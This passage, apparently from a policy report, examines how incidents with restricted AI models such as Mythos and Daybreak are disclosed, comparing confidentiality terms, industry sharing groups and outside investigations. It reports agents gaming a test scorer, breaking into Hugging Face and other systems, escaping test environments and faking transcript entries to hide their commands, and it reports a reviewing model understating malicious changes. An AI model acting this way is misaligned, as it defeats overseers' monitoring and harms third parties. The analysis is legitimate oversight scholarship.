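Anthropic confirmed much less. According to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*, it told reporters that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment, and that it had detected no breach beyond that environment and no compromise of its own systems. In these statements, Anthropic didn't confirm the start date, the size of the group, the contractor's role or the access to other models, or make clear whether it had noticed anything before Bloomberg called. If it hadn't, outsiders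 had used its most closely guarded model for two weeks without its knowledge, which would weaken the claim that the developer sees the most.

Anthropic does not appear to have published any findings on the case since then. Its long reviews from July and September and METR's investigation cover tests in which Anthropic's models reached outside systems. The public still doesn't know when the access ended, which vendor was involved, or whether anyone else had found the same way in. The assurance that the group did nothing harmful comes from a single source, who was close enough to the group to demonstrate the model. Anthropic could presumably check that claim against the prompts, but hasn't said whether it did.

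Silence was defensible in the first days. The group could still use the model, and its members could have learned from a detailed notice which account to abandon and which messages to delete. A description of the route might also have helped other enthusiasts use it before the vendor changed anything. By December these reasons were much weaker, because Anthropic had had eight months to close the route and preserve the evidence.

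Anthropic also had an interest in saying little. It was suing the US Defense Department for blacklisting it as a supply-chain risk, in a dispute about how safely anyone could control its AI. As The Next Web pointed out in *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, the incident complicated Anthropic's case. A developer that decides alone what to release will sometimes have to decide whether to publish evidence against itself, though the lawsuit doesn't show why Anthropic stayed quiet.

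In the meantime, David Lindner, security chief of Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, so a leak "was bound to happen". He added that if a random Discord group had got in, China already had too. That was a guess, and Anthropic has published nothing that would let readers judge it.

### What another partner needed to know

Suppose a bank was a Glasswing partner and its security chief read these reports on 22 April. The chief would have wanted to know whether the bank was exposed and what to look for.

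| What the security chief needed to know | Why it mattered to the bank | What was public |
|---|---|---|
| Which vendor's environment the group used | The bank might use the same vendor | Nothing |
| Whether the group could read other customers' sessions | They might list unpatched flaws in the bank's software | Only that Anthropic had detected no breach beyond the vendor's environment |
| Whether the group used any partner's credentials | The bank would have to replace its own | Only the reported role of a contractor |
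| When the access began and ended | The dates determine which logs to search | A start date of 7 April, from Bloomberg's source |
| Which accounts or addresses the group used | The bank could search its own records for them | Nothing |
| Whether Anthropic had closed the route | The bank might have the same weakness | Nothing |

Anthropic could have answered all six questions in a private message to its partners, about fifty organisations at the time, without helping an attacker much. It may have done so. No partner seems to have said so publicly, but the partners had signed confidentiality terms. CISA might otherwise have passed on a warning, but it did not have access to Mythos at that point, according to Tech Brew.

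### Glasswing's confidentiality terms

When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it promised to share what it learned so that the whole industry could benefit. But its partners were to keep their findings inside the programme and pass them to Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*. The agreements are not public, so outsiders know them only through press reports and Anthropic's statements.

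An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that partners' agreements included confidentiality protections because the partners had wanted them at the outset, though there was "never a specific Glasswing NDA" (non-disclosure agreement). *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (Babu, 2026) explains that partners wanted assurances before they shared sensitive findings and worried that attackers would target them. The worry about attackers is easy to understand, since a company known to have Mythos is a possible way to gain access to it and probably holds a list of its own weaknesses.

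Techzine's *Anthropic allows partners to share findings from Mythos* states that Anthropic did not impose the confidentiality, but its only evidence is the same spokesperson. The office of Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, describes the terms as NDAs that had stopped participants from sharing information about critical flaws. A confidentiality clause can have that effect whatever it is called and whoever asked for it, so the two accounts differ less than they seem to.

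The partners' stated reasons explain only part of the restriction. Banks that show Anthropic their flaws want them kept confidential, and banks that fear attack want to stay anonymous. Neither reason requires stopping a bank from telling a supplier about a flaw in the supplier's product. Yet the old terms evidently restricted the partners' own findings too, since there would otherwise have been little to revise. Anthropic may have used one broad clause for everyone or wanted to control the timing of disclosure.

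The terms were not a complete ban in practice. On 21 April, four weeks before Anthropic announced the revision, Mozilla said it had used Mythos to find and patch 271 flaws in its Firefox browser. Publishing them carried little risk because they were in Mozilla's own product and it had already fixed them.

In the week before 18 May, Anthropic began telling partners that it had loosened the terms. Partners may now generally say that they take part in Glasswing, and may decide for themselves whether to share what they learn through it, including working methods, tools and code. According to Babu, they may share it with other firms' security staff, trade associations, public authorities, open-source maintainers, journalists and anyone else.

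The condition is that partners follow the norms of responsible disclosure, also called coordinated disclosure. The Next Web interprets this as allowing a reasonable time for a patch and leaving out details that would help someone build an attack. According to Tech Brew's *Mythos was built behind closed doors. Now everyone’s on notice*, researchers customarily allow 90 days.

Gottheimer's office took some of the credit, saying that Anthropic announced "carve-outs" after he wrote to the company. Quartz dates his letter to Monday 18 May, when Anthropic had already been informing partners for several days. The letter therefore can't have started the change, but an earlier approach from him, or similar pressure from other lawmakers and regulators, may have.

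The revision gave the developer less control over the release of findings. A partner that finds a vulnerability in someone else's software can now report it directly to the owner. According to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*, routing everything through Anthropic could have created a bottleneck as the number of flaws grew. Quartz reported that US banks with Mythos were passing findings to community and regional banks without it. The smaller banks still depend on a larger one choosing to tell them.

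### Findings made with the model, and incidents involving it

Suppose a Glasswing partner wants to warn the others that someone stole an employee's login and used Mythos for a weekend. The terms, as Anthropic described them to the press, let the partner share what it has discovered by using the model, which doesn't include a stolen login. Reuters also used the wider phrase "information about cyber threats", which could be stretched to cover the theft, but a cautious lawyer would tell the partner to ask Anthropic first. The developer would then be making the decision again.

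Responsible disclosure also supports letting the developer decide. A partner that finds a security flaw in Firefox tells Mozilla first. By the same rule, it would report a weakness in Anthropic's access controls to Anthropic and wait before telling others. The usual disclosure deadline doesn't help much here, because it runs until a patch is ready. A stolen login has to be replaced within hours, and anyone else the thief might target needs a warning.

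Gottheimer stated a broader principle, that contracts should never restrict anyone from "warning others" about urgent cyber risks, which would include warnings about the stolen login. The reported revision doesn't clearly go that far. Anthropic could remove the doubt by adding a sentence that allows partners to tell one another, and anyone affected, about unauthorised use of the model.

OpenAI's published overview of its Daybreak terms also contains no rule on whether customers may publish their results, criticise the model or tell others about an incident. It limits customers to approved internal work on systems they own or have permission to test, and bars them from reselling access or extending it to their own customers, although a separate partner programme exists for outside-facing services. Customers may have signed fuller agreements, so they can't assume from the overview that they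 are free to speak.

### Depending on the developer for access

A customer may hold back criticism even if its contract does not forbid it. OpenAI's overview says that no purchase or commercial agreement guarantees access to Daybreak. In August, the company announced partnerships with 16 major security vendors (CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services*). According to OpenAI, approved partners can build its models into their products and managed services. A vendor that did so could lose part of its product if it lost access. It might therefore hesitate to publish an account of an incident that embarrassed OpenAI, even if OpenAI had never threatened it.

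There is little public evidence of such an effect, and at least one partner did raise a concern. In June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. The administration then demanded that Anthropic either fix a jailbreak (a way around its models' safeguards) or take the models off the market, Fortune (2026) reported. Amazon was a launch partner in Glasswing, but it is also a major investor in Anthropic, so it has much less to fear than a small security firm would. Jassy also took his concern to the government in private, which did not directly warn other partners.

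Defenders' response to the withdrawal that followed showed how much they valued access. More than 100 security experts and leaders, some from Adobe and Nvidia, asked the administration to lift its directive, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). They called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but not "uniquely good". Many said they regularly used other models, including open-source ones. Signatories who could turn to another model were better placed to criticise a developer than a firm that had built its product around a single model.

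Individual users have the least leverage. On 19 August, several people reported on OpenAI's forum that their access to Daybreak Blue had disappeared without notice. One had received approval eight days earlier. In the thread, *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, OpenAI's staff blamed a technical issue that affected "a limited set of users" and said they had emailed those users a way to verify again. Some who tried were rejected or could not start the process.

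In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a user who had held access for more than a month describes losing it, reapplying as instructed, and being told that the account might be ineligible. Support staff confirmed the original technical fault but said they could not restore the earlier approval or change the new result.

OpenAI later gave a slightly different account on its help page, saying it had corrected a technical issue in its verification process and removed access from the affected accounts. "This was our error," it wrote, adding that reapplying did not guarantee restored access. This suggests that the error may have let in some people OpenAI would otherwise have rejected, which would explain why some of them were rejected when they reapplied. Nothing in the forum posts or OpenAI's explanations points to retaliation, and none of the users linked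 their loss of access to anything they had said about the company.

The episode still shows why a researcher might be careful. OpenAI allows no appeal against a failed verification, and its support staff can't give the specific reason for one. A later version of OpenAI's help page tells users who lose access over a security setting or a change of plan to check their notice for the requirement they no longer meet. But someone who published an awkward finding and then failed verification couldn't tell whether the failure was an error or a punishment, and OpenAI would struggle to prove that it hadn't retaliated. A written reason and a review by someone outside the programme's staff would protect both the researcher and OpenAI.

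## The case for sharing inside closed, trusted groups

A security vendor that won't criticise OpenAI in public, for fear of losing its access, might still describe an incident to thirty peers who have promised not to repeat it. Supporters of closed groups likewise expect a developer to admit a stolen login within hours if everyone told can act on the warning and has agreed to keep it private. A public notice takes longer because lawyers and press officers review it first, and it tends to leave out the details that other defenders could search for, as Hugging Face's notice of 16 July did.

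A developer that shares incident information with competitors will want more than a promise to keep it secret. If OpenAI warns Google that OpenAI's newest model can escape from a common type of test environment, Google also learns how capable that model is. OpenAI will want an assurance that Google's security staff will use the warning to protect Google's own systems and won't show it to Google's product planners. Closed groups therefore agree in advance on who may receive the information and what they may do with it.

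Competition law also limits what rivals may tell one another, since private talks about products and release dates can turn into an agreement not to compete. In *The AI Security Landscape*, his June testimony to a House subcommittee, Meserole (2026) called for clear guidance on what security information companies may share under existing competition and export control law. He also wanted clarity about when the government might have to publish sensitive information that a company had given it voluntarily. Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, which has to answer these questions whenever its members talk to each other.

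### Precedents from ordinary security

The US government has encouraged closed groups since May 1998, when President Bill Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 63. The directive told federal officials to encourage the owners of critical infrastructure, such as banks and power companies, to set up a private centre that would gather reports of attacks, remove sensitive details and pass on the rest. It envisaged one centre, designed largely by industry, but industries set up separate information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), so organisations such as banks and hospitals share mainly with others in their own industry.

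The financial sector's FS-ISAC began work in 1999. A bank that has seen a new kind of attack can report it through a secure portal, under its own name or anonymously. Analysts check the report, remove anything that identifies the bank, add advice and send it to the other members with a TLP label. Those members learn which address to block and how the attacker worked, then search their own systems and can report back. The bank gives up little by reporting, and it can expect the same service when another member is attacked.

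The Cyber Threat Alliance, through which security companies exchange intelligence, requires each member to contribute a minimum amount. An automated platform scores what members send, so a company can't just pay a fee and read what its competitors have found. This works because security companies see new malware every day. AI developers have serious incidents much less often, so a quota for them would also have to count near misses and newly found jailbreaks. It might also encourage members to send trivial reports just to meet the minimum.

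### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

The closest equivalent for restricted models is the agreement that the Frontier Model Forum announced on 28 March 2025, a date recorded in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. The parties are the Forum's six members, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They may share information only if it falls into one of three categories:

- Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in the models themselves. Examples include jailbreaks, inputs designed to make a model misbehave, and tampering with the data it learns from.
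- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members may name suspected attackers, describe their routes and pass on indicators.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make biological weapons, attacking networks or acting without human direction.

The agreement also limits how recipients may use the information. In its May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum listed nine permitted uses, all meant to make frontier AI safer and more secure. A recipient may use the information to detect threats, monitor for misuse, prepare its incident response and look for the same flaws in its own systems. It may strengthen its safeguards, design safety tests and create training examples that close a known safety gap in its models. It may also use the information in safety research and in its internal policies.

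These limits are hard to check. If Anthropic sends the other members prompts that led one of its models to produce working exploits, Google is allowed to use them to train its own model to refuse such requests, but not to train a model to write better exploits. Anthropic would have trouble telling from outside which Google had done. The Forum's published descriptions don't cover how it would detect a violation or what would happen after one. Members have to trust that their competitors keep security staff and product staff apart.

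The Forum says it has built legal and technical arrangements that protect members' intellectual property and ensure compliance with competition law, but it has published little about how they work. The three categories probably help, since none covers prices, customers or sales plans. Capabilities of concern are harder to handle, because a report that an unreleased model has become very good at attacking networks is both a safety warning and news about a competitor's next product. Restrictions on use make it possible to share such a report, but the recipient still learns about the competitor's product.

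The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026, its first account of results, reported that members had shared collections of jailbreaks, improved safety procedures and information about security flaws, and had used them to make their models and systems more secure. The Forum had also used the exchange to develop guidance and test data for prompts that have both legitimate and harmful uses in cybersecurity or biology. In May, the Forum called the first year's results promising and said that the exchange had led to concrete improvements across the member firms.

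The Forum didn't identify any of those improvements or say how many reports members had shared with each other, so for now outsiders have to rely on its word. A confidential group can't publish its best examples without breaking confidence, but it could publish totals, or the typical time between a discovery and a warning, without embarrassing anyone.

The events of July give some reason for doubt. Both OpenAI and Anthropic belong to the Forum, and some of OpenAI's staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission in late May. The agreement covers models that act on their own, so a warning about this would have fallen within its scope. Yet Anthropic searched its own test records only when OpenAI's public statement in July prompted it to, although the Forum's channel had by then existed for sixteen months. Perhaps OpenAI never sent a warning, because the people who saw the problem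 didn't grasp its importance or didn't tell whoever dealt with the Forum. Or perhaps it sent one that Anthropic overlooked.

The Forum plans to try the arrangement with non-member companies, starting with other frontier developers. It also wants to open secure channels to governments and other interested parties, and to distribute safety tools that are too sensitive to publish. In May it was still exploring how to share with governments.

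### What could have passed through it in April

The unauthorised use of Mythos Preview in April 2026, reportedly through a contractor, clearly falls within the agreement's threats category. Anthropic could have told the other five members a good deal about it without publishing anything.

| What Anthropic could have sent | Category | What another developer could have done |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts and addresses the group used | Threats | Searched its own logs for the same people |
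| The name of the vendor and the contractor's role | Threats | Checked whether it used the same vendor and what the vendor's staff could reach |
| How the group worked out where the model was | Threats or vulnerabilities | Tried the same guess against its own unreleased models |
| How the access escaped notice, if it did | Vulnerabilities | Tested whether its own monitoring would have caught it |

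The other developers had good reason to want this information. The group had reportedly reached other unreleased models at Anthropic, so it might have targeted another developer next. Anthropic may have shared some or all of the information. Neither Anthropic nor the Forum appears to have said so, but a well-run confidential channel would leave no public trace.

Most of the organisations with access to Mythos would not have received the warning this way. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were both Forum members and Glasswing partners. Apple, JPMorganChase and some forty other organisations were only partners, so they depended on Anthropic to contact them directly. AI developers outside the Forum would also have missed the warning, even if they used the same vendor.

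The permitted uses may tightly restrict Microsoft, which runs servers for many other organisations. If it received the group's addresses through the Forum and found one of them in a hospital's logs, it would want to tell the hospital. Searching the logs could count as threat detection, but warning the hospital is harder to fit under any of the nine uses, which concern the security of AI models and the recipient's own systems. Microsoft would probably have to ask Anthropic first. Under an ordinary TLP:AMBER label, it would not have to ask before telling a client that needed to know.

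The Forum would answer that it kept the agreement narrow deliberately. It argues that a well-defined scope brings together the technical teams who can fix a problem, while vague mandates give members too many reports of little value and can leave a warning undelivered because nobody has the job of receiving it. That is a fair defence of the Forum as a channel between developers, but the hospital still has to rely on some other channel.

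### Three channels with a wider membership

Three other schemes would involve more organisations. An industry alliance has proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), while the AI-ISAC and the White House's coordination group, Gold Eagle, are government projects. Their status in late 2026 was roughly as follows.

| | SAFE | AI-ISAC | Gold Eagle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Developers, customers, cloud and test firms, researchers, infrastructure operators, governments | Undecided; meant to connect AI companies with all infrastructure sectors | Federal agencies, AI developers, infrastructure companies, open-source groups |
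| Governance | Independent of any one company or industry segment, under the draft | Homeland Security in the lead; industry's share undecided | Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department |
| Scope | Incidents and near misses involving AI systems | Threats to AI security | Software flaws found with AI |
| Status | Draft, no launch announced | Planned, no launch announced | Receiving reports since August |

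SAFE comes closest to what a victim would want. The chipmaker Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July, six days after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack on Hugging Face. The Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source software projects, introduced the SAFE draft on 4 August in *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) and named Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat among the drafters. It compared SAFE to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets people in aviation report safety problems confidentially. The comparison only partly fits, because US aviation regulators waive some penalties for people who report to NASA, and a private exchange can't offer that.

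Under the draft, SAFE would collect reports in confidence, notify affected organisations, and turn recurring failures into guidance and detection rules. According to Cybersecurity Dive, members would have 72 hours to tell customers about a credible exposure of data, four business days to report an incident to the exchange, and 30 days to publish a preliminary report. Security, legal and investigative constraints could delay publication.

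If Anthropic had belonged to such an exchange in April, and the deadlines had run from Bloomberg's story on 21 April, it would have been expected to report to the exchange by 27 April and give the public a first account by 21 May. Anthropic could have cited a continuing investigation to delay the public account, but it would have found it harder to explain why it had told the exchange nothing.

The draft also calls for evidence that would have been relevant to the summer's incidents. THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026) lists prompts, tool calls, logs, model versions, credentials and a full timeline among the records that members might have to preserve. Reviewers would ask whether a cloud, testing or data partner had undermined a safeguard that others assumed was in place. Something similar had happened in Anthropic's tests. Possible recommendations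 include blocking internet access by default, listing permitted targets, and stopping an agent automatically when its permission is unclear.

Near misses may be the most useful information for these groups to share. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs pointed out that when an agent uses access it should never have had, "there's no patch to issue and no vulnerability identifier to publish". Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, also reports his view that an agent which tests a boundary and fails never makes the news, although other companies running similar agents need to know about it. OpenAI's agents behaved that way for weeks before July. Existing disclosure practice covered the flaw in JFrog's software but not the agents' habit of looking for ways out.

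The draft's main weakness is that OpenAI and Anthropic hadn't joined the alliance as of August, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Amazon and Microsoft are members, according to InfoCom's *Η Open Secure AI Alliance θέτει το SAFE σε δημόσια διαβούλευση* (2026), which put the membership at more than 120 organisations. Both also belong to the Frontier Model Forum and could in principle carry lessons from one group to the other, but the Forum's limits on use would seem to prevent it. When the Linux Foundation took over the alliance's governance on 2 September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still presented SAFE as a request for comments. The alliance doesn't appear to have opened the exchange since.

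The US government had planned something similar in July 2025, when President Trump's AI Action Plan called for an AI-ISAC led by the Department of Homeland Security. SC Media's *AI-powered cyber defenses for critical infrastructure advanced by Trump ‘action plan’* reported that the plan proposed no increase in spending. Cybersecurity Dive observed that the AI-ISAC would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of an industry. A developer could report a stolen key to the centre once, and the centre could alert banks, hospitals and power companies through the ISACs they already belong to, which neither the Forum nor FS-ISAC can do alone.

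In February 2026, the government's plan for an AI information-sharing center was still a draft memo. Nick Andersen, CISA's head of cybersecurity, said he knew of no timetable, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. Officials were weighing how to divide leadership between government and industry and didn't want to duplicate what companies already had. Andersen also hoped a good design would keep industry from later feeling the need for "a separate, parallel group". Six months later, SAFE proposed one. The government doesn't appear to have announced a launch. Meserole told Congress in June that improving existing channels would be quicker than creating new institutions.

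Gold Eagle moved much faster because its task was narrower. Trump ordered it on 2 June, and the White House launched it on 14 July to bring AI developers and essential services together over software flaws that AI had found (Reuters, *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*). A senior official said it would stop organisations wasting effort on the same flaws. The White House wouldn't name the companies involved (Hadas Gold, CNN, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, 2026). At the launch, it also didn't explain who would run the group day to day or how the group would protect sensitive data (SC Media, *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*, 2026).

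Participation in Gold Eagle is voluntary, and Mondaq's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* expected an early focus on financial institutions. CISA and the Treasury launched the reporting tool in August. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* explains that the tool checks incoming reports and removes duplicates. Qualifying reports then become cases on VINCE, the platform CISA already used for coordinated disclosure. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* pointed out that companies considering joining still faced questions about liability and confidentiality.

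A developer could use Gold Eagle to report the flaws that let OpenAI's agents escape from Artifactory, since they were in another company's product. It would be harder to report that strangers had been using the developer's restricted model through a contractor's account, because Gold Eagle is built around patches and no software maker could patch that. Gold Eagle, the only one of the three schemes known to be operating, therefore doesn't cover most incidents with restricted models.

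### The diminished role of CISA

Warnings from a small group of AI companies need an intermediary to reach a rural hospital or a town's water supplier. In the United States, that would ordinarily be CISA, which works with infrastructure operators in every sector. But CISA was much weaker by the start of 2026. The Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University, wrote that the administration had cut the agency's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. CISA also had no Senate-confirmed director, and the White House had proposed cutting its budget by a further $700 million.

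CISA also had little say in how the government responded to Mythos in the spring, according to two unnamed sources in Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). One source said that Andersen joined early calls between the White House and technology companies but had little influence.

CISA regained some ground over the summer through Gold Eagle, but it was missing from the public discussion of the AI task force that the White House later formed as a separate body of advisers. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported on 2 November that experts thought the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators as a result. At its 12 November meeting, the task force discussed national standards under which AI developers would report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. Members also considered how infrastructure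 companies could describe attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. The 2015 law that protects much of today's sharing was due to expire the following month.

CISA's weakness matters to the argument for closed groups because supporters of these groups usually assume that warnings will spread in stages: the developers tell each other, an agency or an ISAC removes the sensitive details, and everyone else hears soon afterwards. If the agency has too few staff or isn't included in the discussions, the warning may go no further than the developers.

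### Who is left out, and what might bring them in

The people most likely to suffer from an incident mostly don't belong to the Forum. Hugging Face, for example, is not a member. If OpenAI had told the other members in May that its agents were using exposed tokens to write to Hugging Face's site, five competitors would have known but Hugging Face would not. Small, poorly funded operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government don't belong either. Meserole himself told Congress that they were especially at risk, since AI makes it worth attacking targets that skilled criminals once ignored.

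Independent researchers supply some of the evidence. In its account of the November meeting, which CNA carried, Reuters reported that AI firms had disclosed some of the year's breakouts only after such researchers discovered them. A researcher who had seen the developers' private warnings might have known sooner what to look for.

One remedy is to admit more members. The Forum intends to, but its first candidates are other frontier developers, which hold the same kind of evidence as the present members. SAFE's draft goes much further and includes researchers, customers and infrastructure operators. But each addition makes a leak more likely, and a live indicator sent to 120 organisations may well reach the intruder. Groups usually handle this by widening the audience in steps. For example, the developer and the known victims might get the intruder's address on the first day, and the whole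 membership might get it once the developer has closed the route.

Sanitised summaries could reach people who will never be members. FS-ISAC can hide a bank among thousands of institutions, but the Frontier Model Forum has six members, only some of which offer restricted models, so readers of a notice about "a developer's restricted model" would have few names to choose from. Removing names can also remove a summary's value, because a bank that learns that intruders got in through an unnamed vendor can't tell whether it uses the same one. Summaries work better when they describe methods. For example, a one-line warning in May about agents escaping through package servers would not have identified anyone.

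The third proposal is to take control of the group away from the companies whose failures the group discusses. SAFE proposes a structure in which no single company or industry segment controls the findings. An independent board could decide that a developer must tell a victim that same day, whereas six competitors might each prefer to wait until the others agreed. But a board can pass on only what members give it. As of August, the alliance had a victim of the summer's best-known incident among its drafters, but neither of the developers whose models had broken into other companies. Both developers were in the Forum, which had no victim as a member.

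Independent researchers might still decline an invitation. Members of a closed group give up the right to repeat what they hear. This matters little to a company, which would rarely have published the material anyway, but researchers depend on publishing for their income and reputations. A researcher who had been told in confidence about OpenAI's agents, and then found their messages on a public wiki, would have to show that the discovery was independent before writing about it. SAFE could address this by letting researchers submit findings and receive warnings about their own systems without joining the confidential discussions, and by stating that membership never restricts the use of information a person has found elsewhere.

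## The case for outside investigators and compulsory reports

Because a sharing group sees only what its members send, some practitioners want outsiders to read a developer's records after a serious incident, and want the law to specify which incidents a company must report. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Delangue, would go further and legally require companies to publish agent traces, which record what engineers asked the agents to do and what the agents did.

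A company that judges its own incident has an interest in a mild verdict, but it can also get the verdict wrong in good faith. In July, Anthropic described its three break-ins as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept referring to the real internet as a simulation. In September, Anthropic took much of that back after re-running parts of the Mythos 5 session with stronger hints that the systems were real. The model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames biased reasoning and recklessness in its models as well as the faulty network settings. A developer that had read only the July account might have checked its own network settings but not its models' behavior.

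Anthropic made this correction itself, before METR had reported on the same break-ins. But the outside investigation had already helped uncover a fourth break-in, from January 2026. Anthropic found it in August while assembling transcripts for METR, in a set that its July search had missed. It then notified those affected, who might have waited much longer to hear if nobody outside the company had asked for the records.

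### Six days inside OpenAI

The fullest test of outside investigation so far followed the attack on Hugging Face. Fortune reported that OpenAI was already running its own review, with external advisers and oversight from its Safety and Security Committee. On 29 July, OpenAI also agreed to admit three researchers: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, who worked under contract to METR. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), appeared on 26 August.

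The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They first worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion, and they noted in a draft that this set was incomplete. For the last visit, OpenAI supplied a larger set of 1,196, which included every session it could find from 7 to 13 July that had accessed the agents' main message board. In all, the investigators reviewed about 1,300 transcripts with the models' raw reasoning, along with 1.2 million entries from the board. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

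The investigators checked OpenAI's claim that the records were complete by picking 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the session that had written each one. They estimated from this sample that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, though gaps in the transcripts left them with a little over 90% of it.

METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models and used about $400,000 worth. The three investigators could not have read all the material in their six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it had misled them. They found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious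 change to Hugging Face's private code. A model from another developer would have been a useful check, if OpenAI had been willing to let one read its transcripts.

OpenAI also set the scope. It chose the period from 26 June, when it says a model first took administrator control of Artifactory, to 13 July, when the attack on Hugging Face ended. This left out the message boards that agents had used in training since May and the later takeover of OpenAI's own systems. The two sides agreed on seven questions, which covered the models involved, their instructions, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had contributed. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the compromise, and the quality of OpenAI's response and planned repairs.

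Hugging Face's customers would probably have asked first about OpenAI's response, but for that they had to rely on OpenAI's own report, published the same day. OpenAI was fairly candid in it, admitting to the missed signals of May and June and acknowledging, as The Next Web noted, that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment when the proper tools failed. But the investigators had not seen the report before publication and didn't check its claims.

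### What the investigators found

The investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand the program that scored the ExploitGym test. OpenAI had first said, in July, that its models were looking for the test's solutions. Many of the agents had tasks that no one could solve by the permitted method (the test's creators estimate that 30–40% of tasks are like this), and within hours they had found another way to generate the answers. The agents thought the scorer would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained by cheating, so they broke into Hugging Face for clues about how it worked. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check.

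They also established the scale. About 1,200 agents used the main board, and roughly 700 joined the attack.

The finding most useful to other security teams is that at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, contained faked entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. All the fakes found were small tests, but the investigators can't rule out better ones, which would be hard to spot. Hugging Face could not have discovered the faked entries from its own servers. A company investigating its own agents now has a reason to compare their transcripts with network logs that the agents could not access.

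The report contains little that a defender could search for. It also leaves out the names of some outside services that nobody had publicly connected with the incident. The operators of those services had to hope that OpenAI would contact them.

### Who sets the terms

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, though it had agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes otherwise. The noted removals include details of how OpenAI had trained and used the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI also limited the investigators to 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, so they paraphrased some of the rest. Readers can see roughly where the gaps are without being able to judge what is missing.

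Wijk and colleagues think the exercise "sets an excellent precedent". They add in a footnote that they knew a report could discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, though they stand by their substantive conclusions. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that other researchers and evaluators worry more about such arrangements, because the leading laboratories have too much influence over independent reviews through limits on publication and control over access.

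The footnote supports the critics, because investigators who depend on the next invitation have a reason to soften their language even if nobody asks them to. But the access was much better than none, and OpenAI twice extended it when the investigators found their evidence insufficient. The terms were also better than some earlier ones. When METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's safety tests of an open-weight model, a nondisclosure agreement required it to submit the post to OpenAI for approval. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review altogether, though it removed nothing.

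Anthropic announced more generous terms on 15 October. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to what Anthropic's own risk assessors have. METR may publish on risks and incidents without Anthropic's approval, and Anthropic can ask for redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, METR may also publicly explain a redaction and say whether it thinks the redaction is justified. These terms are the highest of three tiers, and evaluators on the lowest, such as the biosafety organisation SecureBio, still need Anthropic's permission to publish.

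METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much redaction can matter. The assessment, which began before the new arrangement and is separate from it, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this "makes it harder for others to check METR's work", but argued that publishing the details would have helped other developers go faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). A similar redaction in an incident report could remove the technique that other companies needed to look for.

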